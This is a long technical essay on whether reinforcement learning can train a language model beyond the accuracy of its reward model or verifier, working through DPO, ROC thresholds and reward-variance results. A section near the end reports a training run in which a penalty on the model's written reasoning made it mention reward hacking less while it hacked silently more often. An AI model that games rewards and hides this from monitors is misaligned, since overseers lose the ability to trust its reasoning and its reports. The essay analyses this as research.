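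At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five human contestants solved. A separate system solved the geometry problem, and together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. The systems took up to three days on some problems, while the human contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours.

AlphaProof could therefore write proofs that its scorer, the kernel, could not have found. But the kernel is practically certain to be right about which proofs are valid, so AlphaProof could not be right about that more often. This makes AlphaProof decisive evidence that a policy can produce what its scorer cannot, but no evidence on whether a policy can be more reliable than a fallible judge.

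Lean also only checks that a proof establishes the formal statement. If a translator drops a condition, Lean will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. People translated the Olympiad problems by hand, and prominent mathematicians scored the solutions.

A perfect checker can't help a policy that never produces anything worth accepting. *Leanabell-Prover* (2025) describes another system trained with Lean, which makes a group of attempts at the same theorem, gets feedback only on whole proofs, and compares the attempts with one another. If a policy proves a theorem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 32 attempts has only a 3% chance of containing a success. If only successes are rewarded, a group of failures gives the policy nothing to learn from. For hard Olympiad problems, AlphaProof generated variations of each problem and trained on them during the contest until it found a full solution.

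### Why train a reward model at all?

People wrote the rules that the proof checker Lean applies, but a reward model has to learn its rules from labellers' comparisons. The same comparisons could train the policy directly. Swamy and colleagues proved that training a reward model first gains nothing when the available reward models match the available policies.

The simplest version of the proof replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, a measure of how widely a policy spreads its probability. Direct training looks for the policy that makes the labellers' choices most probable when the logarithm of each answer's probability serves as its score:

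$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_i \log \sigma\big(\log \pi(y_i^+ \mid x_i) - \log \pi(y_i^- \mid x_i)\big).$$

Here $y_i^+$ is the answer that the labeller preferred, $y_i^-$ is the other one, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the Bradley–Terry probability for a difference in strength of $z$. The two-stage method first fits a reward model $\hat{r}$ with the same formula, putting $r(x,y)$ in place of $\log \pi(y \mid x)$. It then finds the policy with the highest sum of average score and entropy, which is

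$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\hat{r}(x,y)}}{Z(x)}.$$

Suppose the available reward models are exactly the log-probabilities of the available policies. Both searches then have the same candidates and the same formula, so the best reward model is $\hat{r} = \log \hat{\pi}$. In the second equation, $e^{\hat{r}}$ is therefore $\hat{\pi}$. Its probabilities already sum to one, so $Z = 1$ and reinforcement learning returns $\hat{\pi}$, the same policy that direct training found. With the KL penalty restored, the direct method is Rafailov and colleagues' direct preference optimization (DPO), and the two methods still produce the same policy provided that the best-fitting policies are among those available.

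In practice, training through a reward model helps. Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia language models to summarise posts, and GPT-4o compared the results with human-written summaries. To keep the comparison fair, they used the DPO loss throughout, with no PPO. In the "online" runs, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new training pair. The reward model started from the same model as the directly trained policy and learned from the same human comparisons. The table gives the percentage of GPT-4o's comparisons that each policy won.

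| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of examples only | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| Direct training on the comparisons | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| Direct training, two passes | 52.2 | not reported |
| Online, starting from the imitation model | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| Online, starting from the directly trained model | 59.3 | 59.4 |

The bottom row is the most relevant to the ceiling because a reward model trained on the comparisons could still improve policies that had already been trained directly on the same data.

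Extra training doesn't explain the difference, since the runs that Swamy and colleagues compared took equal numbers of steps. A bias in GPT-4o's judgements doesn't explain it either, because online training also did better on the training objective, which involves no outside judge. Nearly tripling the number of prompts in online training barely changed the win rate, which is evidence against the idea that extra examples make the search easier even when they add no new information.

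Reward models might also make better use of varied data, but online training still improved the directly trained policy when every answer in the comparisons came from a single policy. Reward models ranked unfamiliar answers more accurately than directly trained policies did, but they were also better on familiar kinds of answer, which also needs explaining. Swamy and colleagues accept that some of these factors may contribute, but argue that none of them is a complete explanation.

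### Searching only the policies that suit a simple judge

Swamy and colleagues think that the reward model learns a fairly simple rule, and that training then finds a policy that does well by that rule. Direct training chooses among all the policies the network can represent, whereas two-stage training can only reach policies that are optimal for some simple rule. In the textbook case, the number of examples a learner needs grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so choosing among a thousand takes a quarter as many examples as choosing among a trillion. These figures only illustrate the idea, because nobody can count the simple rules a neural network can represent.

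But the theorem matched every policy with a scorer, so why should one be harder to learn than the other? The answer is in how a language model writes. It produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and to give the next token the right probability it has to allow for the value of every way the answer could continue. If $s$ is the text so far and $a$ is the next token, the quantity it has to learn is

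$$Q(s,a) = \log \sum_{y \text{ that begins } s,\,a} e^{r(x,y)}.$$

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 50 tokens still to come, the sum over possible continuations has about $10^{235}$ terms. The reward model only has to score the finished summary. Swamy and colleagues point out that you can turn a policy into a scorer by taking a logarithm, but getting a policy from a scorer requires solving a reinforcement learning problem.

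They looked for signs that summaries are easier to judge than to write. When a policy with 6.9 billion parameters wrote up to 25 summaries and a reward model picked one, a reward model with 1.4 billion parameters did nearly as well as one with 6.9 billion. A larger reward model didn't help a 1.4-billion-parameter policy either, though a larger policy did write better summaries. These results fit the hypothesis, but they would also occur if even the smallest reward model had learned all it could from the comparisons. Reward model size can matter, since Gao and colleagues found that larger proxy reward models were less prone to overoptimisation.

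A stronger test is to remove the gap between judging and producing and see whether the advantage of online training disappears. Swamy and colleagues first did this by asking for two-word summaries. Choosing two words takes little planning, so turning a scorer into a policy is almost trivial. The directly trained policy won 21.9% of its comparisons, and online training raised that to only 23.2%.

They also made judging harder by scoring summaries with ROUGE-L, which measures how closely a summary's wording follows a reference summary that the model can't see. A perfect judge would have to know the reference summary, and anyone who knew it could copy it. The directly trained policy scored 0.354. Online training lowered that to 0.352, while another pass of direct training reached 0.358. So the policy could still improve, but the reward model didn't help.

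These are good tests because their results could have contradicted the hypothesis, but they have limitations. The two-word task also replaced the human labellers with GPT-4o, and on the ROUGE-L task, nearly any theory would predict that a reward model without access to the reference summary would do badly. Both tests used only one small policy size.

With unlimited comparisons, direct training should catch up with online training, because the data would show which word is best in every situation. This prediction remains open. When Swamy and colleagues varied the amount of data, online training kept a roughly constant advantage of 10 to 12 points. They infer that summarisation needs far more comparisons than they had.

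The hypothesis is therefore about how much a policy can learn from a limited number of comparisons. It explains how a policy trained through a judge can beat one trained without a judge, which is different from the policy being right more often than the judge.

### Learning to judge without learning to produce

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, dispute part of this explanation. A policy trained directly on comparisons defines an "implicit" reward model, with the score

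$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Implicit reward models often rank answers less accurately than ordinary reward models. Razin, Lin and colleagues prove that an implicit model can learn to judge answers without learning to produce them. This contradicts the explanation that implicit models do worse because they must learn both tasks and producing is the harder one.

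Their construction starts from the reference policy, multiplies the probability of every right answer by $e^{\delta/\beta}$, and rescales all the probabilities so that they sum to one. Every right answer then scores exactly $\delta$ more than every wrong one, so the model is a perfect judge, but its chance of giving a right answer has grown by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. If the reference policy is right once in a billion attempts and $\delta/\beta$ is 5, the new model gives a right answer about once in 7 million attempts.

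They also tested the claim on Hamiltonian cycles by training a Pythia model with a billion parameters on pairs in which one answer was a valid cycle and the other wasn't. On new graphs, the implicit reward model picked the valid cycle 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for an ordinary reward model. But the implicit reward model didn't produce a single valid cycle when asked to write one, even for graphs from its training data.

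This gap is about as wide as an experiment could find, so it supports the general claim that a model can judge what it can't produce. It counts against Swamy and colleagues' more specific claim that directly trained policies make worse judges because they must learn something as complex as a generator. Razin, Lin and colleagues attribute the worse judging to the implicit model's reliance on exact wording. Raising one answer's score may leave a paraphrase's score unchanged or even lower it. In tests on six models, ordinary reward models did better when the researchers paraphrased or translated the answers, but implicit ones did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code.

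Two-stage training may work by narrowing the search, but the ordinary reward model might help just because it is less sensitive to wording. The two-word test doesn't clearly separate these explanations, since a two-word summary leaves little to paraphrase.

### When judging is the harder task

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, doubts that the asymmetry holds in general. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he guesses that most of his disagreement about AI with Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, comes down to whether checking solutions is generally easy. If it is, people can safely delegate a lot of work. Wentworth thinks the ordinary goods in his own house show that checking is often hard. For example, a shopper can compare the price and feel of two keyboards but can't tell which one will hurt the wrists after five years.

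The appeal to P and NP is also weaker than it sounds, because NP contains only problems whose solutions are quick to check. For other problems, producing a solution can be easier than checking one. It is easy to write a computer program that eventually stops, but no procedure can decide for every program whether it stops. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but recognising whether a number is the product of exactly two primes is, as far as anyone knows, hard.

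The usual reply is that a judge can reject any answer that is too hard to check. Someone who wants a program that stops can reject every program that doesn't obviously stop, and someone who wants a product of two primes can ask for the primes as well. This resembles Leike's point about explanations. But the judge then also rejects good answers whose merits are hard to show, so a policy trained this way learns to be convincing within the judge's limits.

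Some qualities have no short proof. Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* gives the example of the code behind a site like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write, while anyone can quickly check that the site works. Checking that no attacker can break in is harder. An engineer can usually confirm a particular hole once someone points it out, but there is no similarly quick way to confirm that no holes exist.

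Leike's *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* anticipates much of this. It concedes that signing your own name is easier than spotting a forged signature, and that an adversary's work may be much harder to evaluate than honest work. If reviewers can't safely run a piece of code that might hide a flaw, rewriting it could be easier than finding the flaw.

The concession about adversaries matters even if the policy is not trying to deceive anyone, because training alone can push it towards outputs that the judge overrates, as happened in the overoptimisation experiments.

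Christiano's side can fairly object that judging can be easier than producing and still be hard. The shopper may miss the keyboard's worst fault and still find it easier to choose a keyboard than to design one. That seems right, and it is enough to show that a judge can train a policy to do what the judge can't. But how good the policy becomes also depends on how often the judge is wrong, and we can't infer that from the fact that judging is easier than producing.

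### Whether language models have the gap

Early evidence on language models was mixed. In *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023), West, Lu and colleagues compared models of the time, including GPT-4, with people. The models could outdo people at producing text and images but did worse at choosing the right answer from several or answering questions about what they had produced. This is a reason not to infer a model's judgement from the quality of its writing. However, because the comparison is with people, it doesn't show that judging was harder than producing for the models.

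Software testing provides a more direct counterexample. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) discusses a study in which language models were better at writing test oracles, which are checks on a program's output, than at telling which existing oracles were correct. The paper attributes this exception to the type of judgement, because deciding whether a check is correct differs from deciding whether a solution is correct. It also points out that listing all the acceptable answers in advance is a form of producing. A model that judges individual answers well may therefore leave valid answers off the list, and a scorer that relied on the list would reject them.

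For facts, the gap depends on how often they appear in a model's training. Davidson and colleagues found that a model can at first neither confirm nor supply an invented fact, and that with more exposure it can confirm the fact but not supply it. This stage is usually temporary, since further exposure lets the model do both. Training on unrelated facts could reopen the gap, because the ability to supply the original facts collapsed while the ability to confirm them faded more slowly.

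They saw the same pattern in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, using closing share prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could generally both produce and recognise recent, widely reported facts, but never fully managed this for the lottery numbers. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score half the time. It accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. If two people disagree about a game and one of them is right, asking GPT-5.4 about each claim separately would therefore lead it to accept only the right claim 70% of the time and only the wrong one about 2%. Otherwise, it would accept both claims or neither.

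A judge of this kind could teach a policy facts that the judge itself can't recall, but it would be unreliable on facts that have changed. When Davidson and colleagues retrained models on a new answer to an old question, the models gave the new answer but still confirmed the old one as well. Rewarding a policy for answers that such a judge confirms would do little to favor the new answer over the old one.

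### What a gap implies about a ceiling

AlphaProof shows that a judge need not limit what a policy can produce. A judge may still limit how often the policy is right, because it can be far better at judging than at producing and still make the same mistakes every time.

Suppose a policy writes 100 answers, of which 60 are right. The judge couldn't have written any of them, but it accepts all 60 right answers and rejects 30 of the 40 wrong ones. It accepts the other ten because it never notices their errors. Its verdicts are therefore right 90% of the time, compared with 60% for the policy's answers. If training makes the policy write only the kinds of answer that the judge accepted, in the same proportions, 60 out of every 70 will be right, or 86%. The judge now accepts everything the policy writes, so its verdicts are also right 86% of the time and it no longer has an advantage. Further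 training with this judge gives no signal for correcting the remaining errors, because the wrong answers earn the same reward as the right ones.

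## The case that the limit binds only where the scorer cannot tell answers apart

Training can't favour the better of two answers that get the same score. This limit is more precise than the claim that a policy can't outperform its scorer, and the formula for the ideal RLHF policy shows where it applies.

### Equal scores keep their proportions

The ideal policy multiplies each answer's probability under the reference policy by exp(score/β) and then rescales. For any two answers to the same prompt, this means that

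$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}\; e^{(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))/\beta}.$$

When the scores are equal, the last factor is 1 and the ratio doesn't change. If the reference policy writes a sound essay three times as often as an unsound one, and both score 14, the ideal policy keeps that 3:1 ratio for any β.

Now group all the answers to a prompt by score, and let $m(s)$ be the average true quality of the reference policy's answers that score $s$. Optimisation changes how often the policy's answers fall into each group, but not the mix within a group, so every $m(s)$ stays the same. If $P^*(s)$ is the share of the ideal policy's answers that score $s$, its average true quality is

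$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[q] = \sum_s P^*(s)\, m(s) \;\le\; \max_s m(s).$$

The inequality holds because an average can't be larger than the largest number in it. For the same reason, the ideal policy can't be worse than the worst group. The ceiling therefore depends on both the scorer, which determines the groups, and the reference policy, which determines the mix of answers in each group.

Best-of-n has the same ceiling. The procedure picks the winner by score alone, breaking ties at random, so a winner with a score of 14 is a random draw from the reference policy's answers that score 14. If $R(s)$ is the share of the reference policy's answers that score $s$ or less, and $R(s^-)$ the share that score less than $s$, the winner's average quality is

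$$\sum_s \big(R(s)^n - R(s^-)^n\big)\, m(s).$$

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves this formula for answers that are either right or wrong. As n grows, the chance that the winner is right approaches the share of right answers in the top-scoring group. For reinforcement learning, *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that as β shrinks to zero, the ideal policy approaches rejection sampling, which draws answers until the scorer accepts one.

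The top-scoring group need not be the best one. As β shrinks, the ideal policy's true quality changes at a rate given by a covariance:

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[q]}{d(1/\beta)} = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi^*}(q, r).$$

So quality improves as long as the better answers among those the policy currently gives tend to score higher. It peaks when the correlation between quality and score reaches zero, and falls if the correlation turns negative. Gao and colleagues' gold scores rose and fell in much this way.

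In practice, the useful quantity is the average quality of answers with nearly equal scores. A real reward model outputs a number with many decimal places, so two answers almost never have exactly the same score. If only exact ties counted, each answer would be alone in its group, and the inequality would imply only that the policy can't be better than the best answer it could give. Nearly equal scores can be grouped because small differences in score have little effect. With β at 0.1, a lead of 0.01 raises an answer's frequency relative to its rival by only about 11%. And if these small differences are unrelated to soundness, favouring the higher scores won't make sound essays more common.

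### A visible merit and a hidden one

Suppose that half of a policy's essays are clearly written and half contain sound statistics. The examiner knows no statistics, so she gives every clear essay a 1 and every other essay a 0. True quality is $v + 2h$, where $v$ is 1 if the essay is clear and $h$ is 1 if the statistics are sound, and each is 0 otherwise. The average quality starts at 1.5, and the maximum is 3.

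How optimisation affects quality depends on how often the two merits occur together in the reference policy's essays. The table shows the average quality in three possible cases.

| Clear essays with sound statistics | At the start | Ideal policy, β = 1 | Best of 4 | Full optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.5 | 2.01 | 2.46 | 2.6 |
| 50% (the merits are independent) | 1.5 | 1.73 | 1.94 | 2.0 |
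| 20% | 1.5 | 1.45 | 1.41 | 1.4 |

In the top row, the share of essays with sound statistics rises from 50% to 80%, even though the examiner could not tell a sound analysis from a mistaken one. This would happen if students who write clearly also tend to know their subject. The policy still stops 0.4 short of the maximum. Every essay now scores 1, so the score can't help fix the remaining 20%.

When the merits are independent, training makes every essay clear without changing their statistics. In the bottom row, training makes the essays slightly worse, perhaps because students who polish their prose run out of time for the analysis. The unclear essays are the best group in that row, with an average quality of 1.6, and training moves away from them. The average score rises from 0.5 to 1 in every row, so developers can't tell from it which row they are in. They would need a statistician to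 check some essays.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell studied a harsher version of the case in the bottom row. In their model, a person cares about several attributes, an agent's reward depends on only some of them, and limited resources force trade-offs between them. In an essay with a word limit, for instance, each sentence added for polish could replace a sentence of analysis. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the conditions under which optimising any such incomplete reward indefinitely makes the outcome arbitrarily bad for the person.

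The loss in the table is much milder, with quality falling only from 1.5 to 1.4. This is because the ideal RLHF policy, unlike Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's agent, cannot keep trading away whatever the reward leaves out. It has to keep the reference policy's mix of clear essays, a fifth of which have sound statistics. Real training has this protection only to the extent that it matches the ideal.

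### Where real training departs from the ideal

Real training can break the equal-score rule even in the simplest case, where the policy stores a separate adjustable weight for each answer. A basic policy gradient algorithm changes the logarithm of an answer's weight at the rate

$$\pi(y \mid x)\,\big(r(x,y) - \bar{r}\,\big),$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the policy's current average score. The first factor is there because the algorithm learns from answers that it samples, and it samples common answers more often. If two answers have the same above-average score, the commoner one therefore gains faster.

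Suppose a policy answers a question correctly 40% of the time, gives wrong answer A 20% of the time and gives wrong answer B 40% of the time. The scorer gives 1 to the right answer and, by mistake, to A, and gives 0 to B. Under the equal-score rule, the ideal policy can be right at most two thirds of the time. But if the algorithm follows the exact gradient without a KL penalty until 95% of answers score 1, the policy is right 77% of the time.

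The extra accuracy comes from training, which has amplified the policy's existing lean towards the right answer, much as a majority vote would, and not from the scorer. If the policy had started with 20% on the right answer and 40% on the wrong one that also scores 1, the same training would have lowered its accuracy to 18%, while the ideal policy would have reached 33%. With a KL penalty, training to the optimum would restore the original ratio between the two answers, but developers usually stop well before then.

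Neural networks complicate this further, because changing the parameters to favour one answer also changes the probabilities of other answers, including answers to other prompts. Wen, Lou and colleagues found some indirect evidence of this in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024). They trained ten reward models from the same Llama 3 model, flipping a different share of the labels each time, and used each one in turn as the ground truth for judging the other nine. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy on mathematics prompts and how much it improved answers to mathematics prompts was 0.61 under best-of-n, but only 0.15 under PPO.

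Wen and colleagues suggest that different kinds of prompt may influence one another during PPO, which can't happen in best-of-n because it handles each prompt separately. The evidence is thin, since it comes from ten reward models, and for code prompts the correlation fell only from 0.72 to 0.53. Still, it fits the mathematics, in which the ceiling is exact for best-of-n and the ideal policy but only a guide for policies trained in practice.

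### Why the scorer's accuracy is not the ceiling

For a scorer that only accepts or rejects, there are just two groups of answers. Suppose the reference policy is right with probability $p$, and write TPR and FPR for the scorer's true-positive and false-positive rates. The share of accepted answers that are right is

$$\frac{p \cdot \text{TPR}}{p \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-p)\cdot \text{FPR}}.$$

Full optimisation makes the ideal policy give only accepted answers, in their original proportions, so this is also how often it will be right.

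A scorer that accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones gives correct verdicts 80% of the time. If 60 of a policy's 100 answers are right, the scorer accepts 48 of those and 8 of the 40 wrong ones, so the optimised policy is right 85.7% of the time, more often than the scorer's verdicts are. If only 30 are right, the same scorer accepts 24 of those and 14 of the 70 wrong ones, so the optimised policy is right 63.2% of the time, less often than the scorer's verdicts are.

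This is easier to see with odds, meaning the number of right answers for each wrong one. Selection multiplies the odds by TPR/FPR, which is 4 here. The first policy's odds go from 1.5 to 6 and the second's from 0.43 to 1.7. A scorer that is right 80% of the time also has odds of 4, so the optimised policy is right more often than the scorer if the reference policy's odds were above 1. The same is true of any better-than-chance scorer that accepts wrong answers at the same rate as it rejects right ones.

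The strong version of the ceiling view is therefore false as a general rule, because a policy can be right more often than its scorer was when judging the reference policy's answers. The scorer accepts all of the optimised policy's answers, so its verdicts on those are right exactly as often as the policy is. Whether another round of selection could raise accuracy further depends on whether the scorer would repeat its mistakes.

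Accuracy also doesn't distinguish between accepting wrong answers, which lowers the ceiling, and rejecting right ones, which mostly adds time. Gupta and Joshi collect measured error rates for many scorers. In one test, AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. In another, a language-model judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. On an even mix of right and wrong answers, the reward model would be right 79% of the time and the judge 75%. But by the acceptance formula, 97% of the answers the reward model accepted would be right, compared with 71% for the judge. The tests used different data, so the exact gap isn't reliable, but they clearly show that scorers with similar accuracy can differ widely in what share of their accepted answers are right.

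Drawing more answers doesn't remove this limit. If a policy is right 30% of the time, ten attempts contain at least one right answer 97% of the time. But with the 80/20 scorer, a random choice among the accepted attempts is right only 63% of the time. Iyengar reports a similar gap for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, a set of competition problems. With enough attempts, the model produced at least one right answer on 98% of problems, but the accuracy of choosing its most common answer stayed near 43%.

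### The strictest threshold

Most scorers give a number, so developers can choose how high an answer has to score before they accept it. Each threshold has its own true-positive and false-positive rates. Plotting these two rates against each other for every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which runs from the strictest thresholds, where the scorer accepts almost nothing, to the most lenient, where it accepts everything.

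Strong optimisation pushes the policy towards the highest scores, which is like raising the threshold. What matters in the end is how many right answers the strictest thresholds accept for each wrong one, or the slope of the ROC curve where the false-positive rate approaches zero. Dorner and colleagues prove that if the curve starts at the origin and is smooth there, with slope $T'(0)$, the accuracy of rejection sampling approaches

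$$\frac{T'(0)\,p}{T'(0)\,p + (1-p)}$$

as the threshold rises. This is the acceptance formula with the slope in place of TPR/FPR. Best-of-n approaches the same limit, though rejection sampling gets there with fewer draws. If some right answers score higher than every wrong answer, both methods can reach 100%.

Two scorers could each accept 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones at their usual threshold, and behave identically at every more lenient threshold, yet differ at stricter ones. The first still accepts right answers at 4 times the rate of wrong ones at every stricter threshold. The second has a stricter threshold at which it accepts 30% of right answers and only 0.3% of wrong ones, a ratio of 100. If the reference policy is right 30% of the time, both scorers give 63.2% accuracy at the usual threshold, which takes an average of 2.6 draws per accepted answer. At an average of 11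 draws, the second scorer gives 97.7% accuracy, while the first still gives 63.2%.

The results up to 2.6 draws would not have revealed this difference. Dorner and colleagues prove that for almost any results up to a given budget, two scorers can fit them equally well, one whose accuracy goes on to become perfect and another whose accuracy falls to zero. If a stricter threshold never makes the accepted answers worse, accuracy cannot fall to zero in this way, but it could still stall, become perfect, or end up anywhere in between. On a grade-school mathematics question, they observed two scorers that gave similar gains at first but very different accuracy later.

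A scorer's overall accuracy is thus a poor guide to its ceiling. If the reference policy is right 60% of the time, the scorer's verdicts at the strict threshold in the example are right only 58% of the time, because it rejects most right answers. Yet 99% of the answers it accepts are right. A developer with enough computing power to draw the extra answers would be wrong to reject this scorer for its low overall accuracy.

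### What the reference policy has to supply

In the formula for the ideal policy, an answer with zero probability under the reference policy keeps zero probability. Language models give almost every answer some probability, so this rules out few answers, but a rare answer must score much higher than the others to become common. One with a reference probability of one in a million must score about 13.8β above all the others to make up half of the policy's answers.

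Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, work out how this limit combines with the scorer's mistakes. They restrict how far a policy may move by capping a different average from the KL divergence: the average, over the new policy's answers, of the factor by which each answer has become more probable. If the cap is $c$, then even a perfect scorer can't raise the share of right answers above

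$$p + \sqrt{p(1-p)(c-1)}$$

If the reference policy is right once in 100 attempts, a cap of 10 limits the new policy to being right 31% of the time. The cap has to reach 100 before the new policy can always be right.

Loosening the cap doesn't solve the problem if the scorer makes mistakes. With no effective cap, the error rate that remains after selection is

$$(1-p)\left(1 - \frac{p\,(\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})}{a}\right),$$

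where $a$ is the share of the reference policy's answers that the scorer accepts. This is the acceptance formula again, written to show how the two weaknesses multiply. The 80/20 scorer lifts a policy that is right 60% of the time to 85.7%, but lifts one that is right 1% of the time only to 3.9%. Nearly everything the scorer accepts in the second case is wrong, simply because there were so many wrong answers to accept.

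This partly explains why people disagree about whether weak scorers are useful, since the same scorer can be useful or useless. It also means that improving the reference policy, such as through better pretraining or better example answers, can raise the ceiling without changing the scorer.

### How a less accurate reward model can teach better

The ceiling describes where optimisation ends up, but developers also care how quickly it gets there. Razin and colleagues find that speed depends on reward variance, which is how widely the scores of the policy's own answers are spread. They prove that the training time needed to improve the policy by a given amount grows at least in proportion to the variance raised to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore multiplies this minimum time by ten.

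Their most extreme result concerns a reward model that is almost always wrong. Suppose there are 1,000 possible essays, and the reward model gives the best one by far the highest score but ranks the other 999 in reverse order of quality. It correctly ranks only the 999 pairs that include the best essay, out of 499,500 pairs in total, so its accuracy is 0.2%. But training against it quickly makes the policy write the best essay, as long as the reference policy already writes that essay occasionally. A reward model that ranks everything correctly except that it puts the worst essay on top has an accuracy of 99.8%, and it trains the policy to write the worst essay.

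These two cases are artificial, but both follow from the ceiling. Accuracy counts all pairs equally, while a strongly optimised policy depends on the highest-ranked answers.

Razin and colleagues also tested real reward models by training a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy, using ArmoRM, a strong reward model, as the ground truth. They made a perfectly accurate reward model by squeezing ArmoRM's scores closer together without changing their order, which gave it a variance of 0.111. They compared it with less accurate models, including one that ranked only 66% of pairs of the policy's own answers correctly but had a variance of 0.630. Training on the perfectly accurate model improved true quality significantly more slowly than training on the less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the imperfect models even worked better than training on ArmoRM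 directly.

Across these reward models, variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true quality after one pass, while accuracy on the policy's own answers correlated at −0.28. The second correlation is negative partly because a perfectly accurate model with low variance was deliberately included, so it doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. In a separate test with public reward models, training on the one with the highest variance raised that model's score the most, but the model was too inaccurate for this to produce the highest true quality.

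The advantage of an inaccurate reward model is also temporary. Razin and colleagues found that true quality levelled off sooner under imperfect reward models than under the ground truth, and could fall if training went on long enough. They note that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for best-of-n, where only the order of the scores matters. Their finding therefore applies when training is limited, and a less accurate reward model that improves the policy faster doesn't necessarily let it reach higher quality in the end.

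Wen and colleagues also found that accuracy predicts results only loosely. Its rank correlation with the quality of the optimised policy was 0.75 under best-of-n and 0.61 under PPO, and reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. When they varied the answers used to measure accuracy, the most informative test for best-of-n was telling middling answers from poor ones, while for PPO, which optimised the policy harder, it was telling the best answers from middling ones. We would expect this from the ROC argument, because the harder the optimisation, the more it matters whether the scorer can rank answers that are already good.

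### A penalty on written reasoning

Google found a blind spot of this kind in a small training run that was not part of any production model. A penalty for reward hacking had reached the reasoning that the model writes before it answers. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives figures for the run, and Cheng (2026) quotes them in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presents the company's approach to the safety of Gemini 4 Argon, a language model.

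During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in that reasoning, but solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

The equal-score rule already predicts part of this. A penalty on written reasoning lowers the score of a hack the model discusses, but it can't distinguish a hack the model doesn't mention from an honest solution. Making discussed hacks rarer therefore raises the share of remaining hacks that the model doesn't mention.

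That can't be the whole explanation, because signs of hacking in the solutions rose. If discussed hacks had become rarer while silent ones stayed as common as before, a silent share of 36.4% would mean that hacking had fallen by 69% overall. If the signs are a fair measure of how often the model hacked, silent hacks instead became about four times as common. One likely reason is that hacks still earned a reward for apparently completing the task, so a silent hack could score better than an honest failure.

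In a comparable run where the scorer could not see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. Google takes this as evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions in the first run. Anyone who had monitored that first run by looking for such mentions would have concluded that the model was hacking much less.

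## Whether the scorer's mistakes are random or systematic

All three positions are compatible with the acceptance formula, because it describes a single round of selection. They differ on what happens when training continues with the same scorer.

In the earlier example, the 80/20 scorer accepts 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, and one round of selection raises the policy from 30% right to 63%. If the scorer then judges a fresh batch of answers each round, and its mistakes are again random, each further round multiplies the odds of a right answer by four. The policy reaches 87% after the second round and 96% after the third, even though the scorer still gets one verdict in five wrong.

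If the scorer instead gives any particular answer the same verdict every time, the policy stays at 63%, because everything it writes after the first round already passes.

The ceiling view fails badly for the scorer with random mistakes, which trains a policy far more reliable than its own verdicts. It is much more accurate for the scorer with fixed mistakes. The third view covers both cases. Random mistakes average out over many rounds, so the scores separate right answers, which earn 0.8 on average, from wrong ones, which earn 0.2. Fixed mistakes don't average out, so the scores stay wrong on the same answers.

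A mixture of random and systematic mistakes can be worse than either kind alone. If the same wrong answers pass in every round, but the scorer rejects a random fifth of the right answers each time, the policy's accuracy falls from 63% to 58% to 52%, and eventually to almost zero. This happens because repeated selection favours the answers that pass most often, which in this case are wrong.

Reward models and test suites usually score a given answer the same way every time, so their mistakes don't vary randomly from one scoring to the next. But a policy rarely writes exactly the same answer twice. If a scorer's mistakes depend on incidental details of wording that the policy can't learn to reproduce, they will act much like random mistakes.

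### Rate, not fate

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) analyzes random scoring mistakes in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for training on right-or-wrong rewards. GRPO draws a group of answers to each question and gives each answer an "advantage", which is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with positive advantages more probable and the others less probable.

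A right answer scores TPR on average and a wrong one scores FPR, so the gap between them is

$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR},$$

which statisticians call Youden's index. A perfect checker has a J of 1, a coin toss has a J of 0, and a checker that accepts wrong answers more readily than right ones has a negative J. The 80/20 scorer has a J of 0.6.

Let $p$ be the probability that the policy answers a particular question correctly. In the simplest version of the model, it changes at the rate

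$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,\big[p(1-p)\big]^2,$$

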